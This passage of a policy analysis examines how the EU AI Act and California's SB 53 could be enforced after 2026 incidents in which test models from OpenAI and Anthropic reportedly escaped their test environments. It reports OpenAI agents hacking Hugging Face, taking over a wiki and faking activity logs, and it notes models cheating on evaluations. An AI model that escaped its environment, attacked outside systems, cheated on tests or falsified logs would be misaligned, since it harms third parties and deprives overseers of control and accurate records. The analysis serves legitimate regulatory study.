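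The broadest argument is that a developer's duties begin before it releases a model. The Commission told Soares that the duties to assess and mitigate risk apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Several passages in the Act support this view. A developer must notify the Commission while it is still training a model that will pose systemic risk. Recital 115, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls for cybersecurity protection throughout a model's lifecycle "if appropriate". By signing the Code, OpenAI and Anthropic also promised to report serious incidents throughout a model's life.

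This argument works well for a model that the developer later sells, because the Commission can treat the test as an early stage in the product's life. It is weaker for a research model that never leaves the company. A recital helps interpret an article but cannot override it, and a voluntary code cannot extend the Act to activities the Act exempts.

The Commission may not need to win this argument to act on the Hugging Face breach, since one of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, a flagship OpenAI product. If Sol was already on the EU market when it took part, OpenAI would find it harder to dismiss Sol's role in the attack as research on an unreleased model. OpenAI could reply that it was testing a special version with the filters off. But the Code's definition of a model covers all the versions that together create the model's systemic risk, including the most advanced ones with few or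 no safeguards.

The Commission appears willing to test its view. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information in the autumn. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, noted that lawyers were already disputing whether the Act covered the tests. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and might open them in December. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That theory would focus on what the companies should have foreseen rather than on what the models did, but the Commission would still have to show that the Act covers internal research.

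The legal question remains open, though on the text alone OpenAI has the stronger position on the research model and the Commission on Sol. Lagodinsky has said that lawmakers would need to update the Act if the exemption proved as broad as its critics fear. In his view, the risk arises when a technology becomes available rather than when a company puts it on sale.

California's SB 53 applies to a developer from the time it starts training a frontier model, and the state's incident form has a line for internal use. The law clearly covered OpenAI's unreleased model, though probably not the attack the model carried out. The EU's Code of Practice clearly covers such an attack, but the AI Act underlying it may not cover the model.

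### Reports that wait for harm

A report would have been most useful to officials in late May, when OpenAI's staff first saw models reaching the internet from a test. A 15-day limit starting then would have required OpenAI to report by mid-June, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Even a limit starting with the 27 June alert would have expired on 12 July, four days before Hugging Face told the public.

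Neither law clearly required a report at that stage. An escape that had not yet hurt anyone would fail California's first three tests, and the fourth would require proof that it demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Code doesn't require a separate report on a "near miss", a serious incident that could have happened but didn't. Signatories need only include data on near misses when they report a serious incident that seems connected to them, so the AI Office would learn of the warning signs at the same time as the harm. The Commission's statement about RubyGems suggests that it would interpret the duty more broadly, but OpenAI did not file that report.

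Arnold and Llerena pointed out that California's test is partly circular, because a developer often cannot tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether an event shows greater danger, until it has investigated. They argued that incident reports exist to produce this kind of information, so a law should not require developers to have it before they report. The Hugging Face case supports their argument, because the best evidence of deception came from an investigation that ended more than a month after the breach.

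A warning might also have reached officials through the summaries on internal use that large developers send to Cal OES, or through an updated model report to the AI Office. But a developer must send Cal OES a summary only if it carried out an assessment, which gives it a reason to assess less. And a model that its developer has never released has no model report to update.

An earlier report might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI's staff had the information and let the evaluation continue, and a Cal OES official reading a short, plain statement would have known less than they did. A fuller report to the AI Office would have had a better chance of preventing it, since its staff could have asked what the models were doing on the internet or warned other developers that ran similar tests.

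Requiring reports before any harm occurs also has drawbacks. In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia's Darden business school, Laseter warned that badly designed rules could discourage companies from coming forward voluntarily and leave governments knowing less. A very broad duty could also give officials too many trivial reports to review, because models often misbehave in tests. METR has found that they "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks.

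The events of 2026 give limited support for relying on developers to report incidents voluntarily. Anthropic and Google disclosed their incidents without any clear legal duty to tell the public. OpenAI disclosed its involvement only after Hugging Face had announced the attack, and it confirmed the takeover of the German wiki only after outsiders had found it. If reporting were mandatory, the number of uninformative reports would depend on which events the law named. A developer can usually establish within days that a model has left its test environment, but may need months to decide whether the model deceived anyone or made a catastrophe more likely.

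## Checking compliance and punishing breaches

An incident report shows officials that something went wrong, but not whether anyone broke the law. A developer can take every precaution and still have an accident, or neglect its duties for years without one. To punish a developer, a regulator has to prove a breach, and this is much easier for some duties than for others.

### What a regulator has to prove

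A missing document is the easiest breach to prove. Anyone can check whether a large developer has published a safety framework on its website, and the AI Office knows whether it has received a signatory's model report. It may be harder to show that the developer was required to produce the document. Outsiders can usually only estimate how many operations were used to train a model, so if a company claimed that its training run used just under 10²⁶ operations, the state would need the company's records to prove otherwise.

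To prove that a developer's statement is false, the regulator needs evidence of what is true. For example, if a developer writes that its filters stop 99 percent of dangerous biology questions, the regulator needs the developer's test results or results from its own tests. In California, the regulator must also overcome the defence that the statement was honest and reasonable.

A broken promise is even harder to prove, because the regulator must establish both what the promise meant and what the developer did, though not whether the promise was a good one. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex stalled over what the promise meant. Emails or logs can often show what the developer decided and did, and when, such as whether an outside laboratory finished its test before the release.

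They do need such a view to show that a safeguard is inadequate. Suppose the AI Office suspects that the filters on the virus model are too weak, and its testers put 300 dangerous questions to the model, phrased as a determined person might phrase them. Twelve get through, a failure rate of 4 percent. If the developer had promised to block 99 percent of such questions, only about three should have got through. It could hardly blame bad luck for twelve, though it could argue that the questions were unrepresentative. If it had promised no figure, the office would have to show that 4 percent is too high. That depends on how much the answers would help an attacker, which other safeguards stand in the way, and how much risk the law allows. The office would need biologists, a version of the model without filters, and a legal argument about what "mitigate" means.

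The EU's central duty is more demanding than California's but harder to enforce. The AI Act partly makes up for this difficulty by giving the Commission stronger powers to investigate.

### The Commission's powers, from questions to withdrawal

Under *Article 91* in the European Commission's edition of the act, the Commission can start by demanding the documents that a developer must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before the Commission sends the request. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer may reply through its lawyers but remains responsible for what they write.

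If the answers are not enough, or the panel of independent scientists raises an alert about systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the Commission can appoint outside experts and demand access through an API (a connection that lets a program send questions to the model) or through other technical means, including the source code. The kind of access matters because testing the public product would show the office how often the filters fail, but not what the model could do for someone who got past them.

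Article 93 allows the Commission to require a developer to mitigate a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can order mitigation only after a technical evaluation.

A developer can offer binding commitments, an option Christoph compares to EU competition law, where a company may promise to change its behaviour and so end an investigation without a finding that it broke the law. Such a deal could be more useful than a fine. If a developer made a binding promise that its filters would pass a named test, the Commission would later only have to prove that the developer broke the promise, instead of arguing about what counts as adequate.

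*Article 101*, in the European Commission's edition, lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can do this if the developer breaks the act's rules, fails to answer a request for information or answers it misleadingly, refuses access for an evaluation, or ignores a measure required under Article 93. It must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. Because negligence is enough, it need not prove that anyone knew about the breach, but it must find out what the company should have known.

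Article 101 sets a single maximum fine for all four breaches. Christoph mistakenly gives a lower maximum, 1 percent or €7.5 million, for ignoring a request or refusing access. The lower figures probably come from Article 99, which covers misleading information given to national authorities. A single maximum gives a developer less to gain by withholding damaging test results. If the maximum for withholding them were only a third of the maximum for the breach they would reveal, withholding them could save the developer money.

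Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply. The Commission must also consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments under the Code. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Enforcement takes time. Christoph sees the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as the closest precedent. Its main duties took effect for the largest platforms in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but none of the Commission's early cases led to a fine in the first year. Even so, Christoph thinks platforms took compliance more seriously once they saw the Commission asking detailed questions.

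### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Each was titled "Simple request for information". Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

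The Commission has not named the companies that received safety questions. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, said that some developers received none because officials had already been in close dialogue with them. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), by the compliance consultancy Nemko Digital, the office asked how developers protect their models and physical infrastructure, including against theft by other AI systems. It also asked what access they give outside evaluators, what they do about the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Nemko Digital dates the requests to the second week of September, so they may have gone out somewhat later than the date Mätzler gives.

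More than 30 companies received separate requests about copyright, including the summary of training content that every developer of a general-purpose model must publish. These requests are unrelated to catastrophic risk, and counting them would make safety enforcement look much broader than it is.

Most of the safety questions are requests for evidence that a signatory of the Code is doing what it promised. This is a sensible start for a new regulator, which can compare companies' answers and ask why one gives evaluators far less access than another. But this approach doesn't address the hardest question, which is whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

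The office also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, and opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build on other firms' models. These channels may matter as much as the questionnaires, because an insider can tell officials about a document they would not have known to request.

### The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic

The next requests followed the summer's breaches. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported, on 14 October, that the Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office had found the two companies' voluntarily published documents insufficient, according to a summary of that report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Virkkunen said that the Commission stood ready "to take all necessary steps".

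Stanciuc reported that the Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. The answer could decide whether it has a case. According to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), Commission officials take an "effect-based view", under which the act's research exemption stops protecting a developer once an escaped agent affects people outside the laboratory, such as Hugging Face's users in the EU. The text of the exemption doesn't mention effects, so the Commission would have a stronger case if it could also point to European victims.

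The Commission might not open the formal investigations that Bloomberg described on 4 December until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies". As of 6 December, the Commission has publicly used only the mildest of its powers and has not announced an evaluation under Article 92, a required measure or a fine.

The AI Office's safety unit, which has grown, would carry out most of any evaluation. Virkkunen told the European Parliament in mid-2026 that the office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the unit, most of them from technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). That is still less than half of the 100 that the leading drafters of the Code wanted for the unit. Epoch AI estimates that about eighteen models were above the EU's training threshold in May,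 or little more than two people per model. Two people can read a model report closely, but they could not also rerun its main tests, follow up incidents and prepare a case that would stand up in court. Christoph notes that there are even fewer independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models, so the office cannot easily fix the shortage by hiring.

### California's single enforcer

Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53. Cal OES cannot fine anyone, and neither a watchdog nor a company harmed by a model can sue under the act.

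The act caps penalties at $1 million per violation but does not define "violation", so a developer's total penalty depends heavily on how a court counts them. If a developer ran a model for 60 days without a safeguard it had promised, a court might find one violation or 60. Writing about the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, Fortune (2026) suggested that penalties could run into the millions, depending on the breach's severity and duration.

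An Attorney General who cannot inspect a model depends on company insiders for information. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It applies to reports made to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power over the employee or the problem, but not to reports made to journalists.

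Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to SB 53 had narrowed who qualifies for protection. "Illusion" is too strong, because California's general labour law already protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the authorities. An engineer on a coding product who saw her company break its published framework could probably report it safely, since SB 53 makes that a violation. She would have less protection if she reported a danger that the framework did not mention, because she would not be reporting a breach of the law. A weak framework omits more dangers, so employees of the least careful developers may have the least protection.

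### Bonta's investigation

When Attorney General Bonta began investigating OpenAI in early September, the company was already bound by security commitments. He had approved its corporate restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement that included these commitments, among them an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarised a Politico report. The agreement resembles the commitments that the Commission can make binding under Article 93, but it arose from a corporate restructuring and covers one company.

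At the end of September, California Attorney General Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that it sought more detail on the security of the company's models and the risks they pose. The California Department of Justice said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that the state was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with its laws.

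By November, the state was accusing OpenAI of stonewalling (Johnson 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). Under Article 101, a developer that gave the Commission an incomplete answer would risk a fine of up to 3 percent of turnover for that alone. SB 53 contains no penalty for a poor answer to a subpoena, so Bonta would have had to ask a court to enforce the subpoena. He sued instead, which lets the state use court procedures to obtain internal documents and question OpenAI's staff under oath.

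Bonta's requested remedies help explain why he relied on laws older than SB 53. He is asking for a court order and any profits that OpenAI made from its risky practices, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). SB 53 offers only the civil penalty.

In return, the state has taken on a heavier burden of proof. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of testing advanced models without adequate safeguards for the public. That is the hardest kind of breach to prove, and SB 53 was written to avoid disputes over whether safeguards are adequate. California is in effect trying to enforce a mitigation duty that its AI law lacks. The state's best evidence may be repetition, since the complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing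 (Barmann). A company that kept testing after dozens of escapes would find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen the next one.

Even so, Bonta wrote that the true extent of the violations is unknown because of OpenAI's lack of transparency. He wrote this four months after the breach, after OpenAI had published a technical report and let in outside investigators.

### What OpenAI's investigators agreed not to examine

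Those investigators came from METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI limited them to events in the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to investigate how effective its safeguards were, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Mission Local reported these limits.

The investigators did valuable work within their remit, including discovering the faked activity logs. But they studied what the models did, and their remit left out nearly everything a regulator would need to prove a breach by the company. The Commission would have to assess the safeguards to show that OpenAI failed to mitigate a risk. To show negligence, it would have to establish what staff knew in May and what they did about it. California would need the same facts to argue that OpenAI "knowingly"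 tested dangerous models.

OpenAI had legitimate reasons to set some limits. A full account of its security failures could help attackers, and a company that expects lawsuits will be careful about what it shows to outsiders who intend to publish. If developers had to accept any terms investigators asked for, fewer would invite them. These are reasons for confidentiality, but a regulator can examine the safeguards and still keep the details secret. Under Articles 91 and 92, the Commission chooses which period and topics to examine, and it does not need OpenAI's consent.

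Violations would also be hard to find, even with full access. Faisal reports that Anthropic searched 141,006 evaluation runs to find its three escapes. If each escape occurred in a single run, an inspector who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 2 percent chance of finding any of them. She would have had to read about 29,000 for an even chance. Inspectors therefore have to rely on automated searches and on the company's logs, which agents may have falsified.

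In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which may give outside checking a firmer basis. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes the bills as creating a state-recognised system for auditing AI, including independent verification organisations. Connecticut and Virginia have similar laws. When auditing is private, a developer can choose a lenient auditor. Certification gives verifiers a reason to be stricter if the state can refuse or withdraw it.

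That probably would not have changed the Hugging Face investigation. METR and Redwood were already competent and independent, but they had no right to look further. SB 53 does not require a developer to hire an auditor. A certified verifier that worked only by invitation could face the same 18-day window, and its official status might make a narrow report look more reassuring than it should.

### What a breach might cost

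A developer tempted to skip a safety test can compare the income it would lose by waiting for the test with the penalty it risks by skipping it. Christoph calculates that 3 percent of the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. This implies annual revenue of more than €300 billion, or €25 billion a month. The table compares Alphabet with a hypothetical company that sells only AI and has just reached SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million.

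Everything else in the comparison is an assumption: a month's delay costs Alphabet 1 percent of that month's revenue, because most of its income comes from other products, and costs the specialist 30 percent; the regulator has a 10 percent chance of detecting the breach, proving it and imposing the maximum fine; California counts one violation; and one dollar equals one euro.

| | Alphabet | Specialist developer |
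|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | €300 billion | €500 million |
| Income lost through a month's delay (assumed) | €250 million | €12.5 million |
| Maximum EU fine | €9 billion | €15 million |
| EU fine multiplied by a 10 percent chance | €900 million | €1.5 million |
| Maximum SB 53 penalty for one violation | €1 million | €1 million |
| SB 53 penalty multiplied by a 10 percent chance | €100,000 | €100,000 |

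On these figures, the EU fine would deter Alphabet but not the specialist. Alphabet should wait if it puts the chance of the maximum fine above about 3 percent, while the specialist should wait only if it puts the chance above 83 percent. The thresholds differ because the specialist would lose a larger share of its monthly revenue by waiting, not because it is smaller. For any company with more than €500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine equals 36 percent of an average month's revenue, so the chance needed for deterrence is the share of monthly revenue lost through the delay, divided by 0.36. If a delay would cost a company more than 36 percent of its monthly revenue, paying the maximum fine would cost less than waiting.

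SB 53's penalty would not deter either company, even if every violation were certain to be detected. To match Alphabet's loss from the delay, California would have to prove 250 separate violations, or bring 2,500 claims if each had a 10 percent chance of success. The penalty might still work where compliance is cheap. Publishing a missing report costs far less than $1 million, and anyone can see that it is missing. The law is therefore best at enforcing the duties whose breach is easiest to prove.

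The EU fine similarly deters most strongly where detection is certain. The Commission always knows when a developer has ignored a request for information, so Alphabet would risk a fine of up to €9 billion by staying silent. A misleading answer is harder to detect.

These sums leave out several factors. Regulators rarely begin with the maximum fine, which weakens the deterrent. But some customers would wait for a delayed model, so the developer would lose less income than the table assumes, and a public finding that it had endangered people could cost it more than the fine. The Commission could also withdraw the model, which would cut off the model's European income for as long as the withdrawal lasted.

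Bonta's demand that OpenAI surrender its profits has an advantage over SB 53's fixed maximum penalty because the amount grows with the company's gain. But if a developer expects to be caught one time in ten, it still comes out ahead on average when it only has to give back the profits from the time it was caught. To deter it, the state would have to take about ten times the gain or catch it far more often.

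## What disclosure and planning rules did in other industries

Fines alone will not deter every developer, so the effect of a duty to publish or to plan depends largely on whether it changes conduct in other ways. Governments have imposed both kinds of duty on restaurants, mines, hospitals and factories for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results.

### How publication can change conduct

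A published safety document protects people only if someone reacts to it, or if managers behave differently because they expect a reaction. Six groups might react, and in each case someone has to read the document, understand it and be able to act on it.

| Who reacts | What they can do | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Buy from a safer competitor | They see the information when they choose, can compare firms, and care about the harm |
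| Investors | Sell their shares or put pressure on managers | The danger threatens the firm's value, for instance through lawsuits or lost sales |
| Employees | Object, resign or report a breach | They know where practice departs from the document, and can speak without losing their careers |
| Rivals | Copy a safeguard or advertise a better one | The document gives enough detail to copy, and safety wins business |
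| Courts | Hold the firm to its statements | The statements are specific, and someone has the right to bring a case |
| Lawmakers | Tighten the rules | They have staff who can interpret the documents, and they act before the harm occurs |

If half of all customers see a safety rating, half of those understand it, and half of those have a safer product to switch to, only one customer in eight will switch.

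Managers can also react to their own company's figures. In 1986, Congress required American factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals, and the government publishes the results as the Toxics Release Inventory. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash 2006) describes managers who were shocked to find their companies at or near the top of the list of polluters and responded with targets, training and closer monitoring. This works only if managers learn something new from the figures. Executives at an AI developer will seldom learn much from a report that their own staff wrote about the company's tests, though a comparison with a competitor might surprise them.

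### Restaurants and mines

The best-known evidence for disclosure comes from restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles County. In November 1997, a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. The county responded with grade cards for restaurants to display, which inspectors began issuing in January 1998. Inspectors had already been visiting restaurants for years, so the main change was that diners could see the results.

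Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Before restaurants had hygiene grade cards, their revenue did not depend on their hygiene scores. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned about 5 percent more revenue than those with a B. The cards also raised inspection scores by about 5 percent. Inspectors might have become more generous, so Jin and Leslie checked hospital records and found a 20 percent fall in admissions for foodborne illness.

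Some cities in the county were slow to adopt the rule, and restaurants there could choose whether to display their cards. Hygiene scores in those cities improved nearly as much as in cities that required display. This may mean that a standard format matters more than compulsion, but owners may also have expected their city to adopt the rule soon.

The hospital result became famous but does not hold up well. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide have since adopted restaurant grading, and Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that officials or commentators cited the result in 61 percent of the debates they identified. Ho and colleagues extended the hospital data from 5 years to 26 and found that a huge salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the cards were introduced. Illness then fell steeply across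 the region. When they applied the original method to nearby counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect.

Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply with the same title, but acknowledged that the fall in Los Angeles was not statistically significant when compared with the rest of Southern California.

Ho and colleagues did not retest the results on revenue and inspection scores, and diners probably responded to the cards. But the hospital records were Jin and Leslie's main evidence against lenient grading. Without that evidence, the higher scores could be partly due to leniency rather than cleaner kitchens.

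How a regulator presents information also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study conducted with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp cut purchase intentions by 12 percent for low-scoring restaurants relative to others. A warning about the worst kitchens cut purchase intentions by a further 9 percent, and restaurants that received a warning became less likely to receive a second one.

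Mine safety provides a cleaner test of whether presentation matters. The Dodd-Frank Act, a US financial reform, required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety records in their financial reports. The records were already public, so any effect had to come from putting known facts in front of investors. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners did not have to file such reports.

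Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* reports that citations for safety violations per inspection hour fell by about 11 percent, and injuries by 13 percent, relative to the comparison mines. In another version of the paper, Christensen and colleagues put both declines at about 11 percent. They also found signs that productivity declined, which suggests that owners made real changes that cost them money.

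Investors seem to have noticed. An earlier draft, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, reported that companies lost an average of 0.39 percent of their value when they disclosed that inspectors had issued an order over an imminent danger. For a company worth $1 billion, that is $3.9 million, nearly four times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation.

Government inspectors graded the restaurants and decided which mine violations to record. Frontier developers write their own transparency reports, so these results are better evidence for publishing inspectors' findings than for publishing companies' own reports.

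### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

Even when the government compiles the figures, the people being measured may find a way to improve their results without doing better work. In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after heart bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added rates for each surgeon. Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were. But a surgeon can see signs of frailty that aren't recorded in any database, so she could still improve her figures by turning away the patients most likely to die.

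Earlier studies had reported large improvements in the quality of care in New York. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) pointed out that death rates among bypass patients could fall without any improvement in surgery if surgeons chose healthier patients. The paper therefore studied elderly Americans who had heart attacks between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had surgery, and compared trends in the two states with trends elsewhere. Surgeons could not change who was in this group, because people who have heart attacks usually end up in hospital whatever a surgeon prefers.

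After publication began, bypass patients in the two states were roughly 4 to 5 percent less ill than the trend in other states would predict, measured by their hospital use in the previous year. Heart attack patients as a whole showed no such change. Surgeons performed more bypasses, but all the extra operations went to healthier patients. In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63 percent of heart surgeons said the published rates had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

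This harmed the sickest patients. Among those who had been in hospital in the year before their heart attack, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4 percent, and repeat heart attacks rose by about 0.5 points, from 5.5 percent. Healthier patients benefited slightly, and hospital costs rose for both groups. Publication also helped direct severely ill patients to teaching hospitals, which may have been better equipped to treat them. Dranove and colleagues still concluded that publication did more harm than good, at least in the short run. They did not study whether surgeons improved later.

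AI developers can choose which dangers to test for and how thoroughly, much as health care providers can choose which patients to turn away. If two developers have equally dangerous models and only one tests thoroughly whether its model can help with biological weapons, that developer will publish the more alarming report.

### When firms report their own figures

Factories measure or estimate their own releases for the Toxics Release Inventory, and they have to report a chemical only if they handle more than a threshold amount. The threshold can make pollution seem to fall faster than it does. Suppose the threshold is 10,000 pounds, and a plant cuts its use of a solvent from 10,500 pounds to 9,500, lowering its releases from 1,050 pounds to 950. Actual releases fall by 100 pounds, but reported releases fall by 1,050 pounds because the plant no longer has to report the solvent.

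Stavins and Miller, in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, summarise research suggesting that such threshold effects account for up to 40 percent of the reported decline in Massachusetts. These effects also make comparisons between plants unreliable. A ranking that used the reported figures to sort plants into four groups, from cleanest to dirtiest, could be wrong 45 percent of the time.

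At least 60 percent of the decline must have some other explanation, and much of that share may be real. It is harder to tell how much of the real decline was due to publication, because the federal law applied to the whole country at once, so researchers had no obvious group of unaffected plants for comparison, and other environmental rules were changing too.

A rise in reported harm can also be a good sign if it comes from more honest reporting. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* notes that closer monitoring may raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. A firm that expects its reports to be checked has a reason to include pollution it used to leave out. Similarly, if AI developers report many more incidents, their models may have become more dangerous, or the companies may have become more honest.

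Greenhouse gas reporting is firmer evidence that a reporting duty can work. Since 2010, US facilities that emit more than 25,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide a year have had to report their emissions, and the government publishes the data in an accessible form. In *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, Yang, Muller and Liang found that the power plants covered by the rule cut their carbon dioxide emission rates by 7 percent. Most people harmed by climate change don't buy electricity from these plants, so disclosure can sometimes influence firms even when the victims are not their customers.

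### What planning laws achieved

In the 1990s, 14 US states adopted laws that made factories plan how to reduce toxic chemicals. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared plants under these laws with others, using data on just over 31,000 plants. Those under the laws reduced their total toxic releases by more and were more likely to change their processes to create less pollution.

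The Massachusetts law, for example, did not make factories carry out their plans, although a state-authorised planner had to certify that each plan was rigorous. Planning alone seems to have changed conduct, as Coglianese and Lazer's model predicts when planning uncovers savings that a firm had overlooked. A factory that wastes less solvent also buys less of it. An AI developer that plans a biology filter or a longer period of testing will usually find costs but no savings, so a duty to plan without a duty to act would probably achieve less than it did for factories.

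Bennear's result may also overstate the improvement, because she measured releases with data from the Toxics Release Inventory and some plants may have fallen below a reporting threshold.

The benefits of planning may also fade. According to *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design*, a study of safety rules by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, planning may first draw managers' attention to problems they had ignored. Once they have solved the easy ones, it can become a paperwork exercise. Some people in the offshore oil industry call this "pencil-whipping", or writing extensive documents that have little to do with what happens on the platform.

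Evidence on accidents is less encouraging than evidence on pollution. Coglianese and Nash describe a study of British facilities that had adopted environmental management systems, internal procedures for planning, monitoring and improving environmental performance. These facilities kept better records and trained their workers better than similar facilities without such systems, but they did not have fewer accidents or face fewer enforcement actions.

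Most of the other research that Coglianese and Nash review links management systems to lower pollution, but the cause is hard to identify. Louisiana-Pacific, a wood products company, introduced its system after the Environmental Protection Agency sued it over air pollution. The lawsuit could explain both the new system and any later drop in its pollution.

### Inspections and safety cases

Inspectors usually visit workplaces that already seem dangerous, which makes it hard to tell what their visits achieve. California's workplace safety agency, however, chose some firms in high-injury industries at random, which helps to solve this problem. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that the agency had not chosen, using data from 1996 to 2006.

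After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.5 percent and the cost of injury claims by 26 percent, according to the US Department of Labor's review of the study. The researchers found no loss of jobs or sales, and inspected firms were no more likely to close. The department rated the evidence "moderate" because the researchers did not know the full list from which the agency drew its random sample, so they had to find comparison firms by matching. The evidence is still better than in most studies of safety rules, because the researchers counted injuries instead of relying on what firms wrote about their own procedures.

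Britain requires each offshore oil operator to submit a safety case, a document showing that its plans rest on a rigorous analysis of the installation's risks. The regulator's experts must examine and approve it before work begins. Britain requires this because inspections for familiar hazards, such as unguarded machines, can miss disasters that arise when several unusual faults combine, and no checklist can cover every combination. The EU Code's model report is similar but does not require approval.

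The British approach needs many experts. According to the National Academies, the British and Norwegian offshore regulators employed relatively large staffs to oversee fewer than 500 facilities. British officials spend days on a platform, watching how people work and talking with them. The US offshore regulator had about 125 inspectors for more than 2,000 facilities, and they often visited several in one day with a checklist.

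Whether safety cases prevent disasters is much less certain. The National Academies' *Summary Assessment* concluded that systematic research was lacking on which types of rules work and under what conditions, and that claims about their advantages were "too often anecdotal". Disasters are rare, so one country's good record may be luck. Most offshore drilling contractors also work in several countries, and many had management systems before a particular regulator demanded them, so it is hard to find a group of companies that the rules did not affect. Support for safety cases rests mainly on sound reasoning and regulators' experience.

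### From common accidents to rare catastrophes

Lawmakers can't use the percentages in these studies to estimate how much an AI rule would reduce the risk of catastrophe. The researchers could measure effects because injuries, citations and heart attacks happen often.

Suppose that without regulation an AI catastrophe would occur once every 20 years on average, and that a rule would halve that rate. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe would be about 61 percent without the rule and 78 percent with it. Such a decade would be likely either way, so it would be weak evidence of whether the rule was working, even though the rule would be extremely valuable if it did work.

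Ho and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. They had planned to use hospital admissions for foodborne illness to judge a randomised trial of restaurant grading around Seattle, but found that random variation would make even a 20 percent reduction hard to detect. They explained in another version of their paper that a few outbreaks cause most of the admissions. Harm from AI could be even more concentrated, with one event causing more harm than all earlier ones combined.

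A regulator could count smaller, more frequent harms instead, but these may have different causes from larger ones. The National Academies warn that offshore operators can reduce everyday injuries with little effect on the risk of an explosion. Similarly, a developer might greatly reduce its model's offensive answers without making the model any less useful to someone building a biological weapon.

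Near misses, such as a model leaving its test environment, are probably a better measure. The National Academies suggest that regulators work with industry to track them. The frequency of near misses may not follow the risk of disaster closely enough to serve as a legal limit, but it could help a regulator judge whether its rules have any effect. AI regulators lack much of this data because developers do not have to report near misses separately.

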